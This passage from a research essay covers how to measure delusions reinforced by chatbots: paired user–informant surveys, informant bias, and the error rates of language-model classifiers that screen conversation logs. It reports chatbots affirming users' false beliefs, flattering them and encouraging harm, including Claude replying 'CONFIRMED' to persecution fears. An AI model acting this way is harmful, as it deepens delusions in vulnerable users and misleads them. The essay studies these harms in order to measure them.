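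The figures on first episodes are similarly uncertain. Raters saw signs of a new mental illness in 58.9% of relatives' accounts and 31.6% of users' accounts. But relatives were not asked about earlier diagnoses, so raters often had no evidence that an illness wasn't new. Agreement on this judgment was also low (kappa = 0.35).

Users reported some things that relatives hardly mentioned. The chatbot had encouraged harm in 20 of the users' accounts, compared with one of the relatives' accounts. Compulsive use appeared in 21.1% of users' accounts and 4.4% of relatives' accounts, and use for emotional support in 30.5% and 5.6%. The users' form included questions about what they had first used the chatbot for and how it had responded, and most relatives have probably never seen the messages. Researchers who relied on relatives alone would learn a good deal about the damage but very little about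 what the chatbot wrote.

The best argument for asking relatives is that they can report a case before the affected person is able to. Symptoms were still going on in 24 of the relatives' accounts, compared with six of the users' accounts. All eight accounts that mentioned recovery came from users.

Recruitment also affects how severe the cases look. Etienne Brisson, who runs the Human Line, began by sending private messages to people who had posted about such experiences on Reddit. He told Michigan Public that about ten of the first 25 replied, and that six of the ten described a death or a hospitalization. In the 185 later accounts, about one person in five had been hospitalized. Stanford's SPIRALS project recruits people by asking "Have you had a harmful experience with a chatbot?", and a user who still holds the belief would answer no.

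### A study that pairs users with informants

A better study would recruit users without mentioning harm, find informants for each one, and ask both groups the same questions about the same days. Nobody appears to have done this yet for chatbot delusions.

The choice of informant can decide the result. If users nominate their own, someone in Brooks's position may well pick the enthusiastic friend over the worried brother. Asking the user, before he sees the questions, to list every adult he has spent time with or spoken to in the past two weeks would be better. The researcher then picks one person from the list who lives with him and one who knows him from elsewhere, such as work, because people in different settings may notice different signs of trouble, as Brooks's colleagues and brother did. The user can veto either choice. The two informants' answers should be kept separate, since an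 average would hide the disagreement between a worried brother and a delighted friend.

Each informant should have known the user since before the heavy chatbot use began, and should have seen or talked to him on at least three days of the week in question. These thresholds are judgment calls. In Taiwan, living together for five years did not produce much agreement, so a study should also record whether the informant saw what each answer describes, heard it from the user, heard it from someone else or guessed. Answers that came from the user are of little use for checking what he says.

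If 2% of users are harmed, a random sample of 1,000 pairs would include only about 20 harmed users. The researcher could instead start with users whose conversations a screening test has flagged. If a quarter of the flagged users are true cases, as in the example at the start, 400 flagged pairs would include about 100 harmed users. That is enough to estimate the share who deny harm to within about ten percentage points. Another 200 pairs from users the test did not flag would show how often informants report trouble when nothing is wrong. Interviewers should not know which users the test flagged.

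Finding 600 pairs would require about 870 suitable users if recruitment went as it did for Gigante and Castel. They tried to contact 154 patients to get 40 pairs. After they excluded those they could not reach, those with another diagnosis and those who had left the clinic, 58 remained, of whom 11 had no family member available and seven refused. Users who are not in treatment and see no reason for a study of their wellbeing may refuse more often.

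Both people should answer within a day of each other. Gigante and Castel did this for all but two pairs, whose interviews were 36 and 78 days apart. With a chatbot user, a gap of 36 days could mean that one interview takes place during the episode and the other after it.

The eight questions below are worded for the user. The informant's version replaces "you" with the user's name in every question, because questionnaires with matching content produce better agreement and "you" can be ambiguous. For example, the Human Line's form for relatives includes the question "What is your gender?" without making clear whose gender to give. The exact dates of the past seven days should appear at the top of each form.

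| | Question | Record that could check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On which nights were you awake after 2 a.m.? | Times of messages to the chatbot |
| 2 | On which days did you eat a meal with someone else? | Calendar, text messages |
| 3 | Which days of work, classes or regular duties did you miss or start late? | Attendance records |
| 4 | Which plans with friends or relatives did you cancel? | Text messages |
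| 5 | What did you pay for, above $100, because of something a chatbot wrote? | Bank statement |
| 6 | Which officials, companies, journalists or experts did you contact about a discovery, a mission or a threat? | Sent emails |
| 7 | Which medicines or medical appointments did you stop, skip or change? | Pharmacy and clinic records |
| 8 | Who told you that they doubted something you had learned from a chatbot, and what did you do next? | Conversation log |

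People can answer all of these questions without saying that anything is wrong. In mid-May Brooks might have answered question 6 with pride, and he and his brother might have agreed on most of the facts while disagreeing completely about what they meant. Answers to question 8 also show whether anyone has challenged the belief and how the user responded. Asking for dates and names allows more varied answers than a yes-or-no question, which should help avoid the bunched-up scores in the São Paulo study.

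Informants need an answer that means "I cannot know", separate from "none". Chiu and colleagues' questionnaire offered only "never", "sometimes" and "often", and they suspect that some caregivers never had the chance to see the patient start a project, such as cooking, without the right materials. Suppose 100 informants answer question 1: 30 report at least one late night, 20 answer "none", and 50 answer "I cannot know" because they were asleep or live elsewhere. Of the 50 who could tell, 60% reported a late night. If the other 50 had not had that option and had all answered "none", the figure would have been 30%.

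### Consent, and what can go wrong with it

The Human Line's form lets a relative write about someone who may not know about it. Removing names gives that person some protection. A paired study links two people's answers, so it needs consent from both, and the user must know who will answer questions about him and what those questions are. A user with a delusion may still understand this, and the interviewer can check by asking him to explain the arrangement in his own words.

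Some users will join the study but refuse to let anyone contact their family. Researchers must respect this and not treat it as a sign of delusion, because people have ordinary reasons for keeping relatives out of their affairs. Researchers should keep these users' own answers and compare them with those of users who agreed. If users who refuse send twice as many messages after 2 a.m., the pairs of users and relatives probably underrepresent the heaviest users, and researchers should state this alongside the published figures.

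Asking users for permission before anything has happened may reduce refusals. When they sign up, they can name two people and agree that researchers may question those people every month. Brooks might have named his brother in April 2025, before he had anything to play down. Users must still be able to withdraw permission at any time, and the study should record the date if they do. A sudden withdrawal after months of cooperation may be worth describing, even though it proves nothing.

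An abusive partner is a more serious problem. A man who controls his wife's money and friendships could use the study to find out what she tells a chatbot, or to get a researcher to record that she is delusional. She may be asking the chatbot for help to leave him. Interviewers should therefore speak to the user alone, before anyone else hears about the study, and ask whether contacting anyone would be unsafe. They should never tell an informant what the user said or that a test flagged the user's conversations. If the user rules someone out, nobody should contact that person to ask why.

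This rule has a drawback, because some users will rule out a caring relative whom a chatbot has led them to fear. One example in the study of Claude conversations was a woman who believed that her husband was poisoning her. An interviewer who hears such an accusation cannot tell whether it is a delusion, a crime or both. Contacting the husband to find out would be dangerous if the accusation is true, so researchers should ask a different informant. Even without abuse, family conflict is one of several sources of informant bias. *Attachment Problems and Mentalizing Capacity Relate to Parent–Child Informant Discrepancies* notes that parents and children who are in more conflict also disagree more about the child's problems.

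Users with nobody close to them are the hardest to include, and isolation is among the most common harms in the Human Line's accounts. A coworker or neighbor may be able to answer question 3 or question 4 and mark the rest "I cannot know". If there is no one at all, an interviewer who calls every week will at least hear changes in the user's speech and mood. The results should list these users as a separate group with no informant, because leaving them out would make chatbot users look better connected than they are.

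### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

Chatbot companies have themselves begun to involve informants. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that the company started rolling out on May 7, 2026. An adult user can name one other adult, who has a week to accept. If automated systems detect talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, the user sees a notice that ChatGPT may alert the contact. Trained staff review the case, and OpenAI aims to complete each review within an hour. If the staff also see a serious danger, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason but includes no part of the conversation.

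The feature may well help people in a crisis, but it produces almost no data on delusions. It responds only to self-harm, so three weeks of messages about broken encryption and surveillance might never have triggered it. It tells the contact that something may be wrong but doesn't collect what the contact has noticed. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of users who have named a contact or the number of alerts sent. Even with those figures, a rise in alerts could reflect more distress, more sign-ups or a more sensitive detector. Users can also remove their contact at any time, including when they begin to hide things.

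An alert also affects what the informant reports, because someone who has just read that a friend may be in danger will start to notice late nights that seemed normal the week before. Any study that uses these contacts should record when each alert arrived and analyze answers given before it separately from those given after.

With permission from both people, a trusted contact could report on the user in a paired study. The user has already named this person, who has agreed to be a contact. Researchers could send both of them the eight questions on randomly chosen dates, whether or not there had been an alert. An outside group should run the study, since users like James would not answer OpenAI frankly. The sample would still include only people who have someone they trust and are willing to say so.

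In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can notify parents when a teenager's linked account shows signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports "encouraging engagement from families" but gives no numbers. In Morrin and colleagues' study, 12 of the 95 users who wrote about themselves were under 18, but only one of the 90 accounts by other people was about a minor. Parents may not have noticed a problem, or may not have known where to report it. OpenAI could learn more by asking each parent, some days after a notification, whether they had noticed anything wrong before the notification and, if so, what.

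## Finding and correcting bias in what informants report

A relative's report depends not only on the user but also on how the relative understood the question, how exhausted she is, what she thinks of chatbots and how much of the user's day she sees. Most research on these influences concerns people who care for someone with dementia, or mothers describing their children. Nobody appears to have measured these influences in relatives of chatbot users, so their size in that group can only be inferred.

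### Two ways to answer for someone else

In 2005, Pickard and Knight named the two viewpoints that distinguish proxy reports from informant reports. A carer takes the "proxy-patient" viewpoint when she answers as she thinks the patient would, and the "proxy-proxy" viewpoint when she gives her own opinion.

*Informal carers' perception on perspective taking when reporting as proxies* (Dagne, Doherty and colleagues, 2026) shows how the wording of a question changes with whose view it seeks. A form can ask for the carer's own view, "How much pain do you think the patient is experiencing?", or it can ask how much pain the patient would say they were in if they could communicate. A woman whose husband winces on the stairs but always insists that he is fine could truthfully answer "a lot" to the first question and "none" to the second.

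*Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives* (Engel, Sokolova and colleagues, 2024) combined 96 studies in which people with dementia and their carers rated the patient's quality of life on the same questionnaire. Carers who gave their own view rated it 0.53 standard deviations lower than patients did. When carers tried to answer as the patient would, the gap was 0.25. Most studies asked carers for only one of these viewpoints, so other differences between the studies may explain part of the contrast.

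A study by Bosboom and colleagues, which Engel and colleagues include, avoided this problem by using both viewpoints with the same people. On a scale from 13 to 52, patients rated themselves 34.7 on average. Carers predicted that patients would answer 32.1, and gave 29.5 as their own view. Carers therefore expected 2.6 points of the 5.2-point gap between their own view and the patients' ratings. The other 2.6 points came from misjudging what patients would say.

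A study of chatbot users could ask for both answers too. The scores below are invented, but they show what Brooks's brother and best friend might have answered in mid-May 2025, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Question | Brother | Best friend |
|---|---|---|
| In your own view, how clearly is Allan thinking? | 2 | 9 |
| How clearly would Allan say he is thinking? | 9 | 9 |

The brother's answers show that he sees a problem and knows Allan does not. The friend's answers show no disagreement with Allan, which could mean that nothing is wrong or that the friend has come to share Allan's belief. If the form had asked only how Allan would answer, the two men's answers would have looked the same.

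Informants may also ignore the instruction about whose viewpoint to take. Dagne and colleagues point out that there is no evidence on whether informants follow it. They asked 29 carers of people with dementia which viewpoint was more useful for telling health staff about pain. Eleven chose the patient's, seven chose their own and ten said either. If a form allows only one answer, carers who prefer the other viewpoint may use it anyway. *Exploring the views of being a proxy* recommends separate answer boxes for the two viewpoints, with space for comments and a question about the carer's relationship to the person.

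### Why carers rate life worse than patients do

In *Quality of life in dementia*, Arons, Krabbe and colleagues (2013) interviewed 175 people with dementia and their carers separately, and asked the carers for their own view of the patient. On a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, scores from patients' answers averaged 82.8 out of 100, while scores from carers' answers averaged 67.1. On a 0-to-100 scale of overall health, the averages were 72.8 and 65.3.

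Some of this gap may arise because the two people are making different comparisons, not because either is wrong. Engel and colleagues cite interviews in which people with dementia compared themselves with others their age, while carers compared them with how they used to be. Similarly, a wife may compare her husband with how he was before he started using chatbots, while he compares himself with people in an online forum who use them even more. A question that specifies the comparison, such as "Compared with January, how often does he see his friends?", removes this source of disagreement.

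Carers also seem to project their own wellbeing onto the patient. In the study by Arons and colleagues, carers who rated their own overall health higher also rated the patient's higher, with correlations of 0.25, 0.43 and 0.20 at three interviews over a year. On the five specific items, the correlations were only 0.11 to 0.13, and none was statistically significant. But the study could have missed a link there, because carers' own scores on those items averaged 88.6 out of 100, and a correlation is harder to detect when most people score near the top.

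Specific questions also produced better agreement. At the first interview, agreement between patients and carers (where 1 is perfect) was 0.50 on the five items and 0.18 on the overall scale. In Rocca and colleagues' study, caregivers likewise agreed with patients most closely about practical skills, such as using a telephone or traveling without getting lost. In an early phase of the research for *Developing a proxy version of the Adult social care outcome toolkit (ASCOT)*, care workers hesitated to judge whether a person felt safe but were more comfortable judging whether the person was safe. Similarly, a chatbot user's brother can report more confidently that the user missed a shift than that the user was afraid.

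Even so, caregivers can be wrong about behaviour that anyone could observe. *The daily life of patients with dementia* compared caregivers' answers about everyday tasks with what an examiner saw the patients do. The two disagreed on most tasks. Caregivers generally underestimated what patients could do, although earlier American and European studies had found that caregivers overestimated it. One suggested explanation is that caregivers do tasks for patients and so stop seeing what patients can do themselves. A wife who has taken over the bills may not know whether her husband could still pay them, but she can say who paid the last one.

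### Exhausted carers

In *The Influence of Caregiver Burden and Mood Symptoms on Informant‐Reported Functional Abilities*, Simone, McKniff and colleagues (2025) studied 183 older adults, 69% of whom had healthy cognition. Each had an informant who rated how well the person managed everyday activities. Informants who felt more burdened tended to report more impairment (a correlation of 0.61). The correlations with informants' depression and anxiety were far weaker, at 0.18 each. The older adults' cognitive test scores and other characteristics explained 13% of the variation in the ratings. Adding the informants' burden and mood raised this to 37%.

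Simone and colleagues had no independent measure of how well people managed, such as an examiner watching them cook or count money, so they could not tell whether burdened relatives exaggerated. People who need more help also place a greater burden on whoever cares for them. In *A comparison of the level of functioning in chronic schizophrenia*, relatives of patients with moderate to severe problems scored 78.5 on a burden scale, compared with 68.1 for relatives of patients with milder ones. *Factors influencing the caregiver burden for family caregivers* reports the same pattern in dementia.

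A gap between the caregiver's report and the patient's does not show whose report is biased. *Assessment of apathy in neurological patients using the Apathy Motivation Index* found that caregivers reported more apathy than patients did. The gap was larger when caregivers felt more burdened (a correlation of 0.57) and when patients had more trouble with daily activities (0.48). Burdened caregivers may exaggerate, or the most impaired patients may both burden their caregivers more and fail to notice their own apathy.

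### Do depressed mothers exaggerate?

Psychologists have argued for decades about a similar question, whether depression makes mothers see more problems in their children than there are (the "depression-distortion" hypothesis). Depressed mothers do report more problems, but they may be right. *Depressed mothers' judgments about their children* (Richters and Pellegrini, 1989) compared mothers' ratings with teachers' and found that teachers also saw more problems in the children of mothers who were or had been depressed. Mothers with depression agreed with teachers about as well as other mothers did.

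Richters (1992), in *Depressed mothers as informants about their children*, set out criteria for proving that depression distorts mothers' reports and applied the criteria to 22 studies. None of the studies that claimed to have found distortion met them. Proving that a mother exaggerates requires an independent record of how her child behaves.

Later researchers studied children's behavior in the laboratory, where observers could rate it too. In *Dysphoria-related bias in maternal ratings of children* (Youngstrom, 1999), 137 low-income mothers rated videotapes, and those in a lower mood reported more negative behavior. In *Convergent validity of and bias in maternal reports of child emotion* (2012), mothers reported on their children's emotions during laboratory tasks. For some emotions, the mother's mental health and personality predicted her report better than the child's observable behavior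 did. This is strong evidence of bias, though it concerns emotions, which are hard to read in anyone.

The effect looks smaller on ordinary questionnaires. *Depressed mood and maternal report of child behavior problems* (Gartstein, Bridgett and colleagues, 2009) used reports from mothers, fathers, teachers and the children themselves, and found that depression modestly inflated mothers' reports of sons' externalizing problems and daughters' internalizing problems. *Does maternal psychopathology bias reports of offspring symptoms?* (2021) examined 8,507 mothers and children and found only very small biases.

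*Assessing Whether Negative Parenting Cognitions Bias Parent Report of Preschoolers' Externalizing Symptoms* (Behrens, Edler and Valentino, 2024) applied the same statistical method as the 2021 study to about 1,120 families. The method tests whether, among parents of children with the same estimated level of aggression, those with harsher beliefs about children answer particular questions differently. Parents with harsher beliefs were more likely to report some behaviors, such as teasing, and less likely to report others, such as disobedience at home. These differences largely canceled out, and corrected scores correlated at 0.99 with uncorrected scores.

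This method can miss the bias that would matter most here. It detects a parent who exaggerates some answers more than others, but it cannot distinguish a parent who exaggerates every answer equally from one whose child has more problems. A frightened sister who sees everything her brother does as a symptom could therefore go undetected. She also differs from most depressed mothers because the person she is rating is the reason she is upset, so the small effects in the large studies may not apply to her.

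### Likely biases about chatbot users

The biases in this table are inferences from the older research and from the circumstances of known cases:

| Possible bias | Likely effect on the report | What to record or compare |
|---|---|---|
| The informant dislikes AI | Counts ordinary use as harm | Her opinion of AI, asked at the end of the interview |
| The informant and the user are in conflict | Blames the chatbot for older quarrels | When each quarrel began, and what someone outside it noticed |
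| News stories offer an explanation | Fits events to "AI psychosis" | Messages she wrote before she read about such cases |
| A lawsuit or custody dispute is under way | Gives her a reason to stress the harm or play it down | Her legal interest, and documents from before the dispute |
| The informant shares the belief | Reports success where there is harm | Her own view of the user's discovery |
| The informant sees little of the user | Misses harm, or repeats what others have told her | Hours together that week, and what she saw for herself |

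News coverage can change what relatives report without anyone being dishonest. A mother who has read about a man who lost his job after months of talking to a chatbot may remember her son's late nights and forget that he had already hated his job for a year. By contrast, Allan Brooks's brother spoke of mania before any newspaper had written about Allan. Allan described the remark to ChatGPT at the time, so the date is on record.

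A form can also suggest answers that informants would not have given on their own. The Human Line form, whose results Morrin and colleagues analyzed, gave relatives boxes for "Psychosis" and "Delusions" alongside events such as arrest and loss of child custody. A relative can know that a court took away custody, but few are qualified to diagnose psychosis. An open question about what the person said and did would leave the diagnosis to the clinicians who read the answer.

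Three of the 90 reports about other people came from ex-partners, which is no reason to discard them. An ex-partner in a custody dispute has a motive to exaggerate, but the dispute may have begun because a parent stopped feeding the children during a delusion. School records, medical appointments and the ex-partner's texts from the time can help show whether the neglect or the dispute came first.

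### Checks on the informant

The simplest check is to compare the dated facts an informant reports with the message log and other records, as with users' own answers. If nine of a sister's ten checkable claims about her brother are correct, a researcher has some reason to trust what she says about events that left no record. That reason is weaker for claims about his feelings, since someone who reports bedtimes accurately can still mistake fear for anger.

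A second informant helps most when the two have not discussed the case. *From Parent to Child to Parent*, a large population study, found that parents' psychological problems were consistently linked with their children's when the same parent rated both, but not when different parents did, so part of the link probably came from the rater. However, *Parental depression and child well being* found that parental depression was linked with children's problems about as strongly when six-year-olds described themselves in a puppet interview. The conclusion can therefore depend heavily on who the second informant is.

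Informants in different roles may still share a tendency in how they rate. Robertson, Cooper and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy rated quality of life of care home residents with dementia*, found almost no average difference between relatives' and staff's ratings (0.06 standard deviations). Yet *Proxy responses to ICECAP-A* cites a Dutch study in which the two groups agreed poorly, and suggests that staff compare a resident with other residents, while relatives compare him with how he used to be. Such disagreement does not prove that either informant is biased, since each may have noticed something true.

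Vignettes can reveal whether two informants use a scale differently. Every informant reads the same short descriptions of invented people and rates them before rating the user. Survey researchers call these anchoring vignettes. Here a sister and a friend rate harm from 0 to 10:

| Person rated | Sister | Friend |
|---|---|---|
| Ana chats for two hours a day. She sleeps and works as usual. | 3 | 1 |
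| Daniel chats for five hours a day about his theory of gravity. He has missed two days of work this month. | 7 | 4 |
| Peter is awake most nights with his theory. He has quit his job and stopped answering his family. | 9 | 8 |
| The user | 7 | 4 |

The sister's score for the user is three points higher than the friend's, but both think he is about as badly off as Daniel, so the gap comes from how they use the scale. If the friend had instead given the user a 1, the same score as Ana, the two would have disagreed about how badly off he is.

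Vignettes correct only for differences in how people use the rating scale. They can't correct a factual error, such as a sister's mistaken belief that her brother has missed work. The correction also works only if she judges the strangers in the vignettes by the same standard as her brother, and she may be more easily alarmed about someone she loves.

Relatives of many heavy users, harmed or not, may say that the user has become withdrawn. To account for this, researchers can recruit a comparison group of users who send as many messages as the suspected cases but whose logs don't show the chatbot affirming false beliefs, and ask their relatives the same questions. If 60% of relatives in the suspected group report withdrawal, compared with 35% in the comparison group, the 25-point difference is a better starting point for estimating harm than the 60%. Morrin and colleagues' figure of 84.4%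 for isolation has no such baseline. But the comparison removes only biases that the two groups share, such as a general dislike of chatbots. It doesn't show how a crisis affects reporting, because relatives in the comparison group have not been through one.

### Adjusting for distress without erasing the harm

To measure how a relative's distress affects their report of harm, a researcher needs a measure of severity that does not come from the relative. In an invented example, clinicians assess severity by interviewing 200 users and reading their logs, without hearing from the families. One relative of each user completes a mood questionnaire and scores the user's harm from 0 to 40. Half of the relatives are distressed.

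| Severity, rated by clinicians | Average score from calm relatives | Average score from distressed relatives | Users with a calm relative | Users with a distressed relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10 | 14 | 60 | 10 |
| Moderate | 20 | 24 | 30 | 30 |
| Severe | 30 | 34 | 10 | 60 |

At every level of severity, distressed relatives score users 4 points higher than other relatives do, so the researcher can subtract 4 from each distressed relative's score. Suppose the study counts a score above 22 as severe harm, and distressed relatives gave 30 moderate cases a 24. The correction lowers those scores to 20, so the study no longer counts these cases as severe.

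Most studies have no clinicians' ratings, so a researcher would see only that distressed relatives gave an average score of 29 and calm relatives an average of 15. A researcher who treats the whole difference as bias will subtract 14 points instead of 4. The other 10 points reflect a real difference in how ill the users are, because severely ill users are much more likely to have distressed relatives.

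| Adjustment to distressed relatives' scores | Users counted as severe | Truly severe among them, out of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 70 |
| Subtract 4 | 70 | 70 |
| Subtract 14 | 10 | 10 |

The larger adjustment misses 60 of the 70 severe cases, including every one whose illness had upset the family. Making no adjustment would have been much better. A regression that controls for relatives' distress but not the user's severity has the same problem. In Simone and colleagues' analysis, the link between cognitive test scores and everyday functioning shrank by more than half when they controlled for informants' burden and mood. The adjustment may have removed bias or part of the real effect of poor cognition, and we cannot tell which from their data.

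Even the 4-point adjustment may be too large. A clinician who sees a user for an hour may rate his harm as moderate when his wife, who is with him at 3 a.m., knows that it is worse. Some of the extra points from distressed relatives would then reflect harm that the clinician missed. If the clinician talked to the wife before rating him, the adjustment could instead be too small, because her bias might have influenced the clinician's rating too.

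The choice of distress measure also affects the result. A burden questionnaire measures the strain of caring for the user, so it partly measures how ill he is. A general mood questionnaire is less affected by his illness, and one completed before the heavy chatbot use began cannot reflect harm that came later. Studies that ask users to name informants in advance could give those informants the mood questionnaire at that point and repeat it every month. A relative who was already depressed at the first questionnaire may be gloomy about everything. If another relative's mood fell only after her brother stopped sleeping, his condition is more likely to have caused her distress. In any case, researchers should publish the unadjusted count next to the adjusted one.

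Adjusting for distress also treats calm informants as the standard, but they can be wrong too. *Bias influencing maternal reports of child behaviour* followed 5,277 families until the children were 14 and found that mothers without emotional problems reported fewer problems in their children than the children themselves did. Brooks's best friend was not distressed in May 2025, so an adjustment for distress would have left the friend's score unchanged while lowering the worried brother's.

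## Detecting harm in conversation transcripts

A conversation log records what the chatbot wrote and how the user answered, so researchers do not have to rely on what the user or a relative remembers. But Allan Brooks's log covers 300 hours, and nobody can read millions of logs like it. Researchers therefore use language models for most of the reading. The published rates of harm are based on what those models flagged, so they depend on how often the models are wrong.

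### Three ways to read transcripts

Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations with almost no bearing on the user's beliefs, values or decisions, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the sample. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded each one from "none" to "severe" for its potential to distort beliefs, value judgments and actions. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also checked for signs that the harm had happened.

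Opus then summarized the relevant behavior in each conversation, software grouped similar summaries, and a language model described each group. No researcher read the conversations themselves. In one group, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or spies were persecuting them, and Claude answered with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

The potential to distort beliefs was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the sample. Another measure, signs that a user had adopted a false belief, appeared in 0.048%, or about 720, and most of these users still held the belief. Most often Claude agreed too readily with what the user already thought; it seldom made up the belief. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling, so the figures include overconfident advice about other people as well as delusions.

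OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what signs of distress look like and how the model should respond, had outside clinicians review them, and used them to measure recent conversations. It calls this an initial analysis that may change materially, and it gives no error rates for the detection.

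The OpenAI figure describes users' apparent condition, regardless of how the chatbot replied. It could include a man with schizophrenia who tells ChatGPT about hearing voices and gets sensible advice to call his doctor. It might not have included Brooks, at least on his calmer days, because OpenAI's guide treats isolated delusions as a less severe signal than psychosis or mania.

Moore and colleagues studied far fewer people in much more detail. They had 391,562 messages from 19 users whose logs showed delusional thinking. After reading samples, a team that included a psychiatrist drafted 53 codes and reduced them to 28. Each code describes a behavior that can appear in a message, such as treating the chatbot as a person. Google's Gemini 3 Flash read every message together with the three before it, and scored each relevant code from 0 to 10 for how well it fitted. For most codes, a score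 of at least 7 counted as a match, but the codes about violence and self-harm, and a few others, required at least 9.

On average across participants, 15.5% of the user's messages and 29.4% of the chatbot's messages endorsed a delusion. Averaging by participant keeps one person, who supplied 31% of all the messages, from dominating the results. These percentages come from conversations that had already gone wrong, so they cannot show how many users have such conversations.

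| What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| Claude conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Claude conversations with signs that a user adopted a false belief | 0.048% |
| Weekly ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| ChatGPT messages with such signs | 0.01% |
| Messages that endorse a delusion, from 19 users known to be affected | 15.5% |

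The 0.076% is a share of conversations and the 0.07% is a share of people, so their similarity is a coincidence. Suppose that 999 users have ten conversations each and one deluded user has 200. Then 0.1% of users are deluded. If a classifier flags all 200 of the deluded user's conversations, it flags about 2% of all conversations, and if it flags only one, it flags 0.01%. A weekly rate is also hard to convert into a yearly one. OpenAI's 0.07% would still be 0.07% after a year if the same people showed signs every week, but about 3.6% if different people did each week.

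The newest figures from a developer concern sycophancy. Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000, and selected those in which people sought personal guidance. According to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A newer model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Flattery is much more common than delusion, so these rates cannot replace the earlier ones. The spirituality figure is still worrying, because religion was the second most common theme, after AI consciousness, among the delusions in Morrin and colleagues' accounts. OpenAI does not appear to have updated its 0.07% figure.

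### Do the models agree with people?

Sharma and colleagues compared their classifier's ratings of 50 English-language conversations with one person's ratings. The person rated each conversation on seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus gave the same level as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time.

The 96% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. The scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". If a tenth of the ratings were severe, this classifier would score 90%. Sharma and colleagues chose Opus over Claude Sonnet 4.5 because of this measure, although Sonnet matched the person's ratings exactly slightly more often.

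A sample of 50 is also far too small to measure false alarms. The researchers deliberately included many conversations that an earlier classifier had rated severe, which is a good way to test whether a model recognizes severe cases but provides little evidence about ordinary conversations. Even if the model had raised no false alarms in 50 ordinary conversations, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 6%, by the rule of thumb that the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of conversations checked. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% would take about 6,000 ordinary conversations with no false alarms.

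The researchers did even less testing of the classifier for harm that had already occurred. They adjusted its instructions until its labels matched theirs on a handful of real examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many in the larger dataset that the examples came from. That argument rules out a high false-alarm rate, but a low one could still inflate the result. A rate of 0.02% would add only 100 cases to half a million conversations, but that would be about two-fifths of the published rate of 0.048%.

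The screening step also misses some real cases. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Haiku discarded about 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe for distortion. If it discarded severe cases at the same rate, the 0.076% figure should be about 0.086%. False alarms could change the figure much more.

OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether the chatbot's replies were desirable. They were not judging whether users were ill, so their agreement is not a check on the 0.07% figure. If half the replies were undesirable, two raters would agree half the time by chance, and 74% agreement, the midpoint of the reported range, would mean a kappa of about 0.48. If only a fifth were undesirable, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be about 0.19.

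Moore and colleagues published much more detail. Three of the researchers rated each of 560 messages without seeing the model's answers. Kappa between the model and the majority of raters was 0.566, not far below the raters' agreement with one another (0.613). But the model had flagged half of these messages in advance, and flagged messages are much rarer in a real log. The 280 messages chosen at random give a better idea of how the model performs:

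| | Raters found the behavior | Raters did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Model flagged it** | 19 | 30 |
| **Model did not flag it** | 6 | 225 |

The model detected 76% of the true cases and correctly left 88% of the other messages unflagged. Its agreement with human labels, corrected for chance, was 0.45 (kappa), and only 39% of its flags were right. It flagged 49 messages where people would have flagged 25, so its raw counts could be about twice as high as a human count. These figures are averages over 28 codes, and the model did better on some codes than others. For users' endorsement of delusions, kappa was 0.40, based on only 20 messages.

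The model scored 100% accuracy at detecting when a chatbot had dismissed counterevidence, but only because neither the model nor most raters found any cases in the 20 test messages. The model then flagged 6,145 messages for this behavior, and nobody knows how many of those flags are correct.

Moore and colleagues recommend using their tool only to produce broad statistics or to select messages for people to read. They warn that it cannot separate delusional logs from ordinary ones. They read every message flagged for the two most serious codes themselves, and confirmed 69 of 81 for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts.

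### When most flags are wrong

Suppose a company screens one million users, of whom 500 (0.05%) hold a delusion that its chatbot has reinforced. Its classifier detects 90% of them and clears 99.9% of everyone else, which is better than any of these studies has demonstrated. It flags 450 true cases and about 1,000 of the other 999,500 users. Only 31% of the flagged users are therefore true cases (the positive predictive value), and the share of users flagged, 0.145%, is nearly three times the true rate. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false alarms from its system.

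In 1978, the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem:

true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator removes the false alarms that would occur if nobody were affected, and the denominator allows for the cases the test misses. In the example, the formula gives (0.00145 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.00045 ÷ 0.899, which is the correct 0.05%.

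The company can make this correction only if it knows the specificity, and a tiny error ruins the result. With the same 1,450 flags, it would reach very different conclusions:

| Specificity the company assumes | Estimated true rate | Estimated number of users |
|---|---|---|
| 99.85% | Below zero | None |
| 99.9% | 0.05% | 500 |
| 99.95% | 0.106% | About 1,060 |
| 100% | 0.161% | About 1,610 |

Assuming a specificity of 99.95% instead of 99.9% doubles the estimate, and a few hundred conversations are too few to determine which value is right. When a harm is rare, sensitivity affects the estimate much less than specificity does. If the company assumed that the classifier detected 80% of cases instead of 90%, the estimate would rise only from 0.05% to 0.056%.

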